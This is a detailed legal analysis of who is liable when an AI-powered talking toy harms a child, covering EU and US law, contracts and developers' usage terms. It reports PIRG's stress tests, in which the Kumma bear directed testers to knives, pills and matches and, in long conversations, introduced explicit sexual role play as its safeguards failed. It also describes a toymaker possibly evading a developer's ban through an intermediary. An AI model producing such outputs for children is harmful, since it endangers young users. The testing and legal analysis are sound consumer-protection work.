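The developer could argue that the model is a service to the hardware maker, not to the bear, because the bear connects only to the hardware maker's server. But the definition doesn't require a direct connection, and it would be strange if an extra server could take a model outside the directive. The developer could also argue that the bear doesn't depend on this model, because the hardware maker could switch to another, as FoloToy did. But that reasoning would also exclude tyres, which are components even though a car can use many brands.

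The family can also argue that the model, as software, is an intangible item connected with the bear, whether or not it counts as a related service. The preamble supports this by treating software as a product even when people use it over a network. Providing API access to a model therefore probably counts as supplying a component, though the directive is too new for any court to have confirmed this.

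One of the developer's best arguments is that the directive's preamble says information is not a product, and what hurt the child was arguably information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

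The family that owns the bear would reply that a newspaper only carries text someone else wrote, whereas the bear is made to produce answers. If its software produces dangerous ones, the software works badly. This seems the better view. The case concerned a printed newspaper and was decided under the old directive, but companies will certainly cite it.

The developer could also deny that it placed anything on the EU market, since its customer was in China. That argument is weaker if the developer sells the same model to European customers. A component maker is also not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The developer might use this defence by showing that its model refuses to discuss matches when its input indicates that the user is a child, and that the hardware maker's standing instruction never mentioned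 children, but the hardware maker would still be liable.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A model that university researchers release for anyone to use would ordinarily be exempt. A company's open-weight model is less likely to be exempt, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. Januschewsky, who builds software himself, would not count on the exemption for a free tool on a company's website, though he says he isn't sure. A model whose licence restricts who may use it, or for what, might also not count as free and open-source software.

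When the exemption applies, it protects the model's developer but not a hardware maker that builds the model into a toy for sale. The hardware maker would be liable for defects in a university's model as if it had trained the model itself.

### Harm, defect and proof

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It covers the burn and would cover scorched curtains, but it does not cover damage to the bear itself. Psychological harm counts only if it is "medically recognised", so a child who is merely upset by a sexual conversation has no claim under the directive. If a hacker copied recordings of her voice, the family would have to rely on data protection law, because copying data does not destroy or corrupt it. Compensation for pain depends on national law, and German law allows it.

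A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, and the particular needs of its intended users, all of which help the family of a four-year-old show a defect.

The public is entitled to expect that a teddy bear will not direct small children to matches. The companies will say that one bad answer does not prove a defect, because every language model occasionally gives one. But a car whose brakes failed once in ten thousand stops would be defective, even if all brakes of that type did the same. The hardware maker can choose not to sell a talking bear if nobody can yet build one that reliably avoids such answers.

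The family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The directive helps by letting a court presume some of this:

- **Defect:** a court presumes one if the bear breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, or if the company fails to disclose evidence it has to provide.
- **Causation:** once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
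- **Either or both:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, the family only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Companies can rebut each presumption, and the family still has to persuade the court that the bear gave the answer. The child may be the only witness, and the only transcript may be on a server in Shenzhen.

The companies are likely to argue that the parents should have locked the matches away. Under the directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce the injured person's compensation. The injured person's own fault can reduce it, as can the fault of someone for whom she is responsible. But a four-year-old is not responsible for her parents, and German law does not hold children under seven responsible for harm they cause. The child's award should therefore not be reduced, although national law may let the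 company seek a contribution from a careless parent. If a parent burned his hand while putting out the fire, his carelessness with the matches could reduce his own award.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to prove for a bear that gives dangerous answers after PIRG published its tests in 2025.

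Another defence normally protects companies against defects that arise after sale, but it does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. This exception affects importers as well as manufacturers. In variant A, suppose the bear is safe when the retailer sells it, and a year later the hardware maker switches it to a worse model. The retailer can be liable for the burn even though it had no say in the change and may not have known about it.

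If several companies are liable, each can be liable for the full amount. The family and the health insurer could claim the whole €35,000 from the retailer, which could then try to recover some or all of it from the others, perhaps under an indemnity (a promise to cover another company's losses from specified claims). The family and the insurer generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the bear reached the market.

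### Which court can hear the claim

The EU's main regulation on court jurisdiction, Brussels I Recast, distinguishes between defendants based inside and outside the EU.

An injured person can sue an EU-based company either in the company's home country or where the harmful event occurred. If a warehouse operator in Poland were liable, the family could sue there or in Leipzig, where the child was burned.

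The harmful event can also be the event that caused the damage. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a cyclist from Salzburg who wanted to sue a German bicycle manufacturer in Austria. He had bought the bicycle in Austria and fallen when the fork came loose during a ride in Germany. The court held that the event that caused the damage occurred in Germany, where the company made the bicycle. He had also fallen in Germany, so living in Austria and buying the bicycle there did not entitle him to sue the manufacturer in an Austrian court.

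For a defendant outside the EU, the regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction to each country's own law. German procedural law lets a court hear a claim where a wrongful act took place, and German courts treat the place of injury as one such place. The court in Leipzig can therefore hear claims against the hardware maker in Shenzhen and the model developer in California, even if neither has an office, a bank account or any other property in Germany.

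A special rule protects consumers who sue over a contract. If a trader directs its business towards Germany, for example with a German-language page that quotes prices in euros and offers delivery there, a consumer in Germany can sue it in a German court, wherever the trader is based. In variant C, the parent could use this rule to sue the Chinese seller for a refund. The burned child has no contract with the seller, so her own claim would normally depend on where she was injured.

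### Which law the court applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law applies to claims for harm that don't arise from a contract. If the injured person and the company are based in the same country, that country's law normally applies. German law therefore governs the child's claim against the German retailer in variants A and B.

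For a foreign company, Article 5 of Rome II sets out three possibilities, and the court takes the earliest that fits:

1. the law of the country where the injured person habitually lived at the time, if the product was on the market there
2. the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product, if it was on the market there
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on the market there.

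For a bear on sale in Germany that burns a child who lives in Leipzig, the search ends at once with German law.

The other possibilities matter if the family buys the bear on holiday, say from a shop in Istanbul, and nobody markets it in Germany. Turkish law then applies instead of German law, because the parents bought the bear in Turkey and it is marketed there. The court in Leipzig could still hear the case if the child was burned at home, but it would have to apply Turkish law, without the directive's presumptions. A court can depart from the list if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

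The regulation also protects a company that could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the country whose law would otherwise apply. In that case, the law of the company's own country governs the claim against it.

The hardware maker can't rely on this exception if it supplies a German retailer. It would also struggle to rely on it in variant C, because its server receives German speech from German homes every day.

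Whether the exception applies to the model developer may depend on whether "the product" means the model or the bear. The developer probably offers the model in Germany itself, but it can argue that it could not foresee the bear being sold there because it saw only requests from a server in China. The family would answer that a company that sells a general-purpose model to anyone who pays can foresee that some customers will build it into consumer goods for export, including toys. If the exception did apply, the court in Leipzig might have to judge the developer under Californian law and the other companies under German law in the same trial.

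Some EU countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, use a 1973 convention for product claims instead of Article 5. When the victim is injured in their home country, the same law usually applies under both.

### The burn claim in the three variants

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable in the EU | Retailer, as importer | Retailer, as manufacturer | Possibly nobody |
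| Liable outside the EU | Hardware maker; probably the model developer if the model was defective | Hardware maker; probably the model developer if the model was defective | Hardware maker; Chinese seller, as importer; probably the model developer if the model was defective |
| Can a court in Leipzig hear the claim? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applicable law | German | German | German, if the bear was marketed in Germany |

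In variants A and B the family would sue the retailer. The brand on the box changes the retailer's legal role but not the amount it owes. The family does not have to work out whether the model, the filter or the standing instruction was at fault, because the retailer is liable for the bear as a whole.

In Variant C, the family has more potential defendants but less chance of being paid. The hardware maker and the Chinese seller are both strictly liable in principle, but an award would be hard to collect from them in China. The hardware maker might also deny that it placed the bear on the EU market, though the service it runs for the bear again weakens that argument.

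Inside the EU, the family would look for the hardware maker's authorised representative, whose name and address should be on the bear or its packaging. If there isn't one, the family would check whether the parcel came from a warehouse in the EU. The hardest case is when there is no representative, the parcel flew directly from Shenzhen, and the marketplace clearly identified the seller as someone else. In that case, no fulfilment company in the EU handled the goods, and the marketplace is not liable under the directive.

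The one remaining possible defendant is the authorised representative that the AI Act ordinarily requires the Californian developer to have in the EU. Article 8 of the directive makes representatives of component makers liable. The directive defines a representative by its written mandate to perform specified tasks, and does not say that those tasks must concern product safety. On that wording, a firm that agreed only to keep the model's technical documentation could be liable for the child's burn if the model was a defective component. The representative would object that it had agreed to handle AI Act paperwork, not to take responsibility for toys, and a court may well agree.

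Variant C is a counterexample to EUbusiness's claim that the new rules guarantee every victim a company inside the EU to claim against, even after a sale through an online platform. Article 8 allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who get nothing because no liable person exists or the liable ones are insolvent.

### Suing a foreign maker in the United States

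A German court can hear the case because the injury happened in Germany. An American court must also consider what the defendant did. Under the US Constitution's Due Process Clause, a state's courts can hear a case against an outside company only if the company has sufficient contacts with that state and requiring it to defend itself there is fair. Three Supreme Court cases show how this works for products.

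*Asahi* (1987) concerned a component maker. A motorcycle accident in California injured the driver and killed his wife. He blamed a faulty tyre and sued, among others, the Taiwanese maker of its inner tube. That company then brought a claim in the same case against the Japanese maker of the tube's valve, demanding that it cover the cost. The driver settled, leaving only the claim between the two companies. All nine justices agreed that California could not hear it.

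The justices split on the more important question. Four thought that a component maker had to aim at California in some way, for example by advertising there or designing for its market, and that knowing its parts would end up there was not enough. Four others thought that a regular flow of goods, together with that knowledge, was ordinarily enough.

The court returned to this question in *Nicastro* (2011). An English manufacturer's metal-shearing machine had cut four fingers off a worker's hand in New Jersey. The manufacturer sold through an independent distributor in Ohio and wanted customers anywhere in the United States, but no more than four of its machines had reached New Jersey. The court ruled 6 to 3 that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, again without a majority for any single rule.

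*Ford* (2021) was better for injured people. One crash killed a driver in Montana and another injured a passenger in Minnesota. Ford pointed out that it had designed, built and first sold the cars in other states. The court unanimously held that Ford could be sued in both states because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models there. A claim has to "arise out of or relate to" the company's business in the state, but that business need not have caused the injury.

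If the bear burned a child in Ohio, a Shenzhen company that had sold thousands of bears to families there would have trouble avoiding an Ohio court. If it had shipped only one bear there, the family could lose on jurisdiction before the court considered the merits. In *Ford* the court expressly declined to consider internet sales. The Californian developer might avoid Ohio by arguing that it dealt only with a customer in China, but the family could reply that the developer sells the same model in Ohio. Either way, the family could sue the developer in California, where it has its headquarters.

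The German family could also sue in California, but the court might dismiss the case. American courts can do this when a foreigner sues and a court abroad is available and much more convenient. The developer would have good grounds to ask for dismissal, because the child, her doctors and the bear are all in Leipzig.

American product liability is mostly state law, and states disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer. A Hong Kong company had sold the battery through Amazon's site, and Amazon had stored and shipped it. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case where a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. A Chinese seller had offered the remote control through Amazon in the same way, but the court held that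 Amazon was not a "seller" under Texas law because it had never owned the product. Under the EU directive, a company that stored and shipped such goods in the EU could be liable, regardless of who owned them, if there was no EU importer or authorised representative.

### Google as a possible component maker in *Garcia*

The closest American case to a claim against the bear's model developer is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. That October, she sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

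Garcia's case against Google, which did not run the app, rested on the underlying technology. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed it at Google while working on the conversational model LaMDA, before they left in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This resembles the European argument about whether a bear's bad answer is a defect or just information.

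She also let the product claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had made a component. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called this "historic" in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling, saying that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed any component part of the app.

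Conway ruled on the pleadings, a stage at which a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a valid claim. She did not find that the app was defective, that it caused the boy's death or that Google had made a component. Her decision does not bind other courts.

Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the case before it reached trial, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

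An ordinary API supplier is less involved in its customer's product than Google allegedly was in Character.AI's. Under a widely used American rule, the maker of a component that is not itself defective isn't liable just because another company built it into a dangerous product, but it can be liable if it substantially helped to integrate the component into the product's design. A model developer that never asked what its customer in Shenzhen was making would therefore have a better defence than one that helped the customer write the bear's instructions and test its filter, even though that help would probably make the bear safer.

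## Contracts: which duties can be passed down the chain

If a German court orders the retailer to compensate the child, the retailer will try to recover the money from whichever company caused the defect. How much it recovers may depend on its contract with the hardware maker. Contracts also govern much of what the companies do before anyone gets hurt, because a model developer can attach conditions to the use of its model and cut off customers who break them.

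The companies can divide duties and costs among themselves this way. They can't reduce what they owe the child or a regulator.

### One duty in three contracts

Suppose everyone agrees that the bear must not talk to children about sex. In variant A, that duty has to pass through three contracts: one between the model developer and the hardware maker, one between the hardware maker and the retailer, and one between the retailer and the parent.

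The first contract is usually the developer's standard terms, which the hardware maker accepts by ticking a box. Developers differ on whether it may build a children's toy at all:

- **OpenAI** allows it. When Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, asked about toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, under which customers must "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI does not let children under 13 use ChatGPT itself.
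- **Google** forbids it. Its terms rule out any service that is aimed at under-18s or that they are likely to use, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report from March 2026. A talking teddy bear breaks that rule however good its filter is.
- **Anthropic** allows it on extra conditions. A spokesperson said that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI.

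Open-weight licences can be looser. Meta's April 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models requires users to follow an acceptable use policy that bans exploiting children and illegally supplying obscene material to minors. Much sexual talk isn't legally obscene, so a toy could say many things that would appal a parent without breaking the obscenity rule.

Some terms also restrict customers by location or ownership. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. The Californian developer in the example accepts a customer in Shenzhen, but a real developer might refuse, and the hardware maker might then buy access through an intermediary. This would add a fourth contract, which could easily omit the duty.

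The retailer has never accepted the developer's terms, so they do not bind it. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a customer to accept certain duties and impose them on its own customers. This works well for some duties, such as not advertising the bear for an age group the developer excludes, forwarding complaints within a day, and stopping sales when told to. But it would be pointless for the retailer to promise that the bear will never talk about sex, because the retailer does not control the model or the filter and never sees the conversations.

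On that point the retailer needs a promise from the hardware maker, and PIRG's tests show why the wording matters. In short conversations, all three toys that the testers could fully examine tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs or send the user to an adult, though Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear, often gave some information first. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, Kumma's safeguards broke down. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. If a supply contract had required only a quick test before shipping, Kumma might well have passed.

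A careful retailer would therefore ask for long test conversations, notice before any change to the model, repeat tests whenever it changes, and the test results rather than just an assurance. In December 2025 the Shenzhen toymaker Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review" of its talking bunny. Daily Voice reports that PIRG tested the bunny again in 2026 and concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were "insufficient".

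The duty takes a different form in the third contract, between the retailer and the parent. The retailer has sold a toy for small children, so if the toy talks about sex, the parent can demand a repair, a replacement or ultimately a refund under EU sales law. A line in the manual telling parents to supervise play doesn't pass the duty on to them.

### Indemnities, caps and governing law

Standard terms usually favour whoever wrote them. Under OpenAI's business terms in 2025, a customer had to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims about the customer's application. In return, OpenAI indemnified the customer mainly against intellectual property claims. The terms generally capped OpenAI's liability to the customer at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and Californian law governed the contract.

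Suppose the hardware maker has 20,000 bears in use and pays the developer €2 a year for each. Under terms like these, it could ordinarily recover at most €40,000 from the developer, even if an update to the model caused every injury. If an injured family sued the developer directly, the developer could ask the hardware maker to pay.

Meta's Llama 4 licence is similar, except that there are no fees on which to base a liability cap. Meta supplies the model as is, without a warranty, and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses. Anyone who uses the model must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from that use. California law applies, and disputes go to California courts.

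The hardware maker and the retailer can negotiate, but both may have overlooked software. A contract written for ordinary plush toys might guarantee the goods for two years. The retailer's liability to an injured person can last ten years from when the bear reached the market, and the hardware maker can change the bear's AI model throughout that time. An indemnity that expires after two years leaves the retailer with most of the risk.

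A country's law can also override a contract. Under Decree 835, for example, a Chinese court might refuse to enforce a clause in the supply contract that lets an American company stop deliveries whenever US sanctions require it.

### What the companies cannot agree away

A contract ordinarily binds only its parties. The child is not a party to any of these contracts, so a liability cap in the supply contract does not limit her claim. For the same reason, if the hardware maker breaks OpenAI's policy on minors, normally only OpenAI can enforce it, and the child cannot. A contract can give rights to outsiders, but developers' standard terms commonly exclude this.

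The hardware maker might try to bind the family directly by requiring the parent to install an app to set up the bear and accept terms under which the maker is not liable for anything the bear says. Article 15 of the EU's Product Liability Directive overrides that clause, because neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person under the directive.

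The app's terms also cannot replace German law with Californian law for the burn claim. Under Rome II, the EU regulation on which country's law applies to such claims, an agreement made before the injury counts only if everyone involved was acting commercially and negotiated it freely. A parent who taps "accept" so that a child can play with the bear is not acting commercially and has not negotiated the terms.

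American courts usually refuse to enforce similar waivers when a new product injures someone. A company may have more success with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. But it may have trouble enforcing the clause against a child who never agreed to it.

Regulators aren't bound by these contracts either. If a German authority orders the retailer to recall the bear, the retailer can't refuse on the grounds that its contract makes the hardware maker responsible for safety. It has to carry out the recall and then try to recover the cost.

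The AI Act appears to contain an exception. A retailer that puts its own brand on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the provider, "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise, according to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk. This could mean that the companies can choose which of them answers to the regulator, or only that they can decide who does the work and who pays. The second reading seems safer for a retailer to assume, since a regulator probably won't want to let a company in Hamburg avoid responsibility because of a private agreement with one in Shenzhen.

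### A €2 million award and a €50,000 indemnity

Suppose another bear, also imported under variant A, leads a child to the matches, and the fire leaves her needing care for life. A German court orders the retailer to pay €2 million. In the supply contract, the hardware maker promised to indemnify the retailer against injury claims, up to €50,000.

The retailer owes the whole €2 million because the cap doesn't limit the child's claim. How much it can recover depends first on what the cap limits. Even without an indemnity, national law lets a company that has paid an injured person seek reimbursement from others liable for the same injury. If the €50,000 cap applies only to the indemnity, the retailer can still use this right, and a court might make the hardware maker repay everything because it designed the bear.

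If the cap covers every claim between the two companies, the retailer probably gets €50,000. Article 15 doesn't help the retailer, because it protects only injured people. The retailer might challenge the cap if German law governs the contract, because German courts review standard terms even between businesses and often strike out broad limits on liability. That is one reason the hardware maker will have preferred Chinese law.

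Now suppose the hardware maker is insolvent and its creditors receive 4% of what it owes them:

| Hardware maker | Limit on the retailer's claims | Retailer recovers | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | None; hardware maker has to repay everything | €2,000,000 | €0 |
| Solvent | €50,000 for all claims | €50,000 | €1,950,000 |
| Insolvent | None; hardware maker has to repay everything | €80,000 | €1,920,000 |
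| Insolvent | €50,000 for all claims | €2,000 | €1,998,000 |

Removing the cap is worth €1.95 million to the retailer if the hardware maker is solvent, but only €78,000 if it isn't. A retailer negotiating a higher cap should also ask to see the hardware maker's accounts and insurance.

The retailer has no contract with the Californian developer, but if the model was a defective component, both are liable to the child and the retailer can seek a contribution from the developer. German law would govern that claim because it governs the retailer's debt to the child. The developer could not rely on the cap in its API terms, which only the hardware maker accepted. German law also divides an insolvent company's share among the others that have to contribute, so the developer could bear a large part of the loss, and its indemnity from the hardware maker would be as worthless as the retailer's.

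(The directive specifically protects small software firms here. If a component's developer is a micro or small enterprise, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff, the manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from it. A large model developer can't use that provision.)

A small importer with €300,000 and no insurance can't pay a €2 million award, whatever promises it holds from Shenzhen. If the model was sound, the retailer and its insurer bear nearly all of it, and if they can't pay either, the loss falls on the child.

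### The AI Act's written agreement

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

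If the bear is high-risk, the hardware maker would need such an agreement with the model's developer. It might cover how the model behaves in long conversations with children, how much notice the developer gives before updating it, and whether an assessor may test the model directly. The agreement could give the hardware maker information that developers don't promise in their standard terms, but it wouldn't determine who compensates an injured child.

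The provision exempts free and open-source tools, services, processes and components offered to the public, but not general-purpose AI models. The hardware maker would presumably need no agreement with the programmers if it used an open-source program that only turns speech into text, but it would need one with the developer of any open-weight language model it used, even under a fully open licence.

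This may be hard to do in practice. Thousands of users may download an open-weight model without its developer knowing who they are, and a standard licence that offers the model without warranty doesn't specify any technical help. A small toymaker that asked a large developer for a separate agreement might not get an answer. It would then have to choose another model or risk breaking the Act.

The EU's AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements. They could help a company without its own lawyers, but a large developer could decline to use them. The developer will also want confidentiality clauses. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets when an original provider has to help a new one, but that passage does not mention the agreement with suppliers.

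These rules apply only to high-risk systems, and to high-risk toys only from August 2028. An ordinary talking bear probably isn't high-risk, so for most AI toys the contract will still be whatever the developer offers.

### The Kumma case

PIRG bought Kumma from FoloToy's website for its 2025 tests. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but buyers could choose other models through a web page. When it ran GPT-4o, it told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match and added that matches were for grown-ups.

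In the long conversations, when a tester raised a sexual topic, Kumma expanded on it. It described sexual role play between teachers and students and between parents and children, which the testers had not mentioned. Murray and her colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, but they were surprised by how readily the bear introduced new and more explicit ideas.

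This was a clear breach of OpenAI's policy on minors. PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had cut off FoloToy's access to its models, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but now suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit.

On Monday 24 November, FoloToy announced that its toys were back on sale after a short audit, which it described as "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" (Landymore, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). The company said it had strengthened its content moderation and deployed better safety rules through its cloud system.

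Which model it now ran on is harder to establish:

| When | What the companies reported or offered |
|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | GPT-4o by default, with other models available (Murray and colleagues) |
| Late November 2025 | Two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 offered on FoloToy's web page; default model unclear (Landymore) |
| 27 November 2025 | A chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform, according to FoloToy's website |
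| December 2025 | Partly GPT-5, according to FoloToy's chief executive; OpenAI said FoloToy was still banned |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.1 still advertised; OpenAI said access was still revoked |

The report about Coze comes from AFP's *AI teddy back on the market* (The Star, 2025), and the March 2026 report comes from Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. The headline about restored access overstated the evidence, since neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed that access was restored.

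FoloToy may have advertised a model it no longer used. It may also have opened an account under another name, as Landymore suggests. Or it may have reached OpenAI's models through an intermediary. Coze, for example, lets customers build chatbots on a choice of models, and its international version has offered OpenAI's in the past. In that case both companies could have been telling the truth, because OpenAI could have closed FoloToy's account while FoloToy kept using its models through someone else's.

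OpenAI could presumably have investigated further, but it published no explanation. A parent who owned a Kumma that winter had no reliable way to find out which developer's terms applied to it.

### How five developers checked their customers

A developer can enforce its rules on children's products more easily if it knows which customers make such products. In March 2026, PIRG published a test of how five developers sign up new customers.

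The testers also tried to build a chatbot that behaved like an AI teddy bear. They succeeded on three platforms in less than 15 minutes each, with "minimal vetting required", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*:

| Developer | Minimum age for its own chatbot | What it asked at sign-up | Simulated bear built |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Basic details, such as an email address and a card number | Yes |
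| Google | 13 | Basic details | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Also the intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Yes |
| Meta | 13 | Basic details | No |
| xAI | 13 | Basic details | No |

Google's result is the most awkward for the developer, because Google's terms prohibit such a product altogether. Anthropic's is less clear-cut because it permits children's products with safeguards, so a simulated bear wasn't necessarily a breach. Asking a question at least creates a record, and if a toymaker lies, the developer has an obvious reason to close the account. But customers who registered as "individuals" rather than "organizations" never saw Anthropic's additional rules for products used by minors, according to NBC News Clone. A one-person toy company could therefore miss those rules without lying.

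xAI's consumer terms set a minimum age of 13, but its terms for business customers omit that limit. A toymaker could comply with the business terms and still offer the chatbot to a child too young to use it under the consumer terms.

OpenAI replied that it had "strict policies that all developers are required to uphold". It said it takes action against developers who break them and runs classifiers, programs that scan traffic for signs of misuse. Such monitoring could work better than a questionnaire, since a dishonest customer can lie on a form but still has to send the child's words to the model. The test can't show whether it does, because a simulated bear that talks only to researchers for a few minutes gives a classifier very little misuse to detect.

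Kumma offers better but discouraging evidence about monitoring. OpenAI had told PIRG that it watches for breaches and gives customers tools to detect harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use them. Kumma was on public sale with GPT-4o as its default model, yet OpenAI announced its suspension only after PIRG had published transcripts.

PIRG also found more than 20 toys online that claimed to use OpenAI's models and five that claimed to use Google's. Some sellers misspelled the models' names or named both companies, so the real numbers may be lower. R.J. Cross, who led the research, told Futurism that she would expect a developer to at least keep a list of customers who say they are making products for children.

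### A day to cut off, ten days to return

The best argument for relying on developers' terms is that developers can enforce them quickly. OpenAI confirmed FoloToy's suspension a day after PIRG's report, while the CPSC's case against Amazon over dangerous products began in 2021 and had only just survived Amazon's court challenge in November 2026. OpenAI also did not have to prove that Kumma had injured anyone, or find a court with jurisdiction over a company in Singapore. A developer that supplies many toymakers can also quickly tighten its rules for all of them.

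However, FoloToy was selling again ten days after the suspension. Losing an account does not keep a toy off the market for long if the toymaker can switch models. The new model's developer may have stricter rules or none, and may not know why the previous developer closed the account.

The suspension may still have helped, since FoloToy said it revised its safeguards before putting Kumma back on sale. But the suspension came during a week of bad publicity, which may have mattered more than OpenAI's contract.

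Developers also have mixed incentives because toymakers are paying customers. OpenAI has a partnership with Mattel, though OPB reports that their first products will be for families and older users, not children under 13. A developer may act quickly against a small company in the news and more slowly against a large partner. If it cuts off a toymaker by mistake, its terms may leave the toymaker with little remedy, and the bears that families bought may stop talking.

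A retailer can put pressure on a toymaker by refusing to buy a toy, whichever AI model the toy uses. The toymaker then has to find new shops, which is harder than finding a new model. In November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled toys that PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). But retailers don't have this leverage when a toymaker sells directly, as FoloToy did when it sold Kumma to PIRG from its own website.

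## Obtaining evidence and collecting a court judgment abroad

When a bear comes straight from China, as in variant C, an injured child may have nobody in the EU to sue. Suppose the Leipzig family therefore sues the Shenzhen hardware maker and the Californian model developer in Leipzig, for the €15,000 that a court might award for the child's pain and scarring. The court can hear the claim, but the family still has to serve it on both companies, prove what the bear did and collect any judgment. Each step depends partly on authorities in another country.

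### Serving the papers

A lawsuit normally cannot proceed until the defendant has formally received the claim, a step called service. Germany, China and the United States belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, which requires each country to name a central authority to receive court papers from abroad.

In China, the Ministry of Justice receives requests to serve court documents under the Hague Service Convention. It checks each request and sends it to the Supreme People's Court, which passes it down to the intermediate court for the defendant's area. That court serves the company, and proof of service returns through the same chain. Every document needs a Chinese translation. Missing translations are a common reason for rejection, according to Legal 500's *How to Serve Court Documents in China under the Hague Convention*.

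The whole process takes about six months, according to *China*, a page from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which administers the convention. In March 2021, the page gave an estimate of three to four months. Chinese courts cut the time for civil cases by 12 days in 2025, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II* (2026), but that is a small reduction compared with a six-month wait.

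Sending court documents by post would be much faster, but China does not allow it. A local court in Offenburg, Germany, mailed its judgment against a Beijing furniture seller to the company. China's Supreme People's Court said the judgment had not yet taken effect against the company, so a Chinese court could not enforce it.

The same problem could arise later in the case. German procedure lets a court order a foreign defendant to name someone in Germany who can receive papers. If the defendant names nobody, the court can post later documents, including the judgment, to the defendant. This saves months, but a family that hopes to collect in China should ask for formal service of every document.

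Serving the claim in California is easier because the United States does not object to service by post. The Leipzig court can ordinarily send the claim to the developer by registered mail.

### If a defendant ignores the case

A German court can enter a default judgment against a company that has received the claim and does not respond. The court treats the family's factual allegations as true, so the family needs no transcript. It checks only whether it has jurisdiction and whether the allegations justify the claim.

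If proof of service never comes back from China, a German court can still give judgment under Article 15 of the convention and Germany's declaration under it. At least six months must have passed since the request went out through a proper channel, and the court must have made every reasonable effort to get the proof. A Chinese court would probably refuse to enforce such a judgment, since nothing shows that the company knew about the case.

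A hardware maker with no property in Germany may be sensible to ignore the case. Doing so saves the cost of German lawyers and risks only a judgment that the family may never collect. The model developer has more to lose, because it probably has European customers who owe it money.

### Where the evidence is

If the companies do defend the case, the family has to prove its claim with evidence that is mostly on their servers:

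| Evidence | Who probably has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript of the conversation | Hardware maker; the developer may keep the text for a short time | Whether the bear told the child where the matches were |
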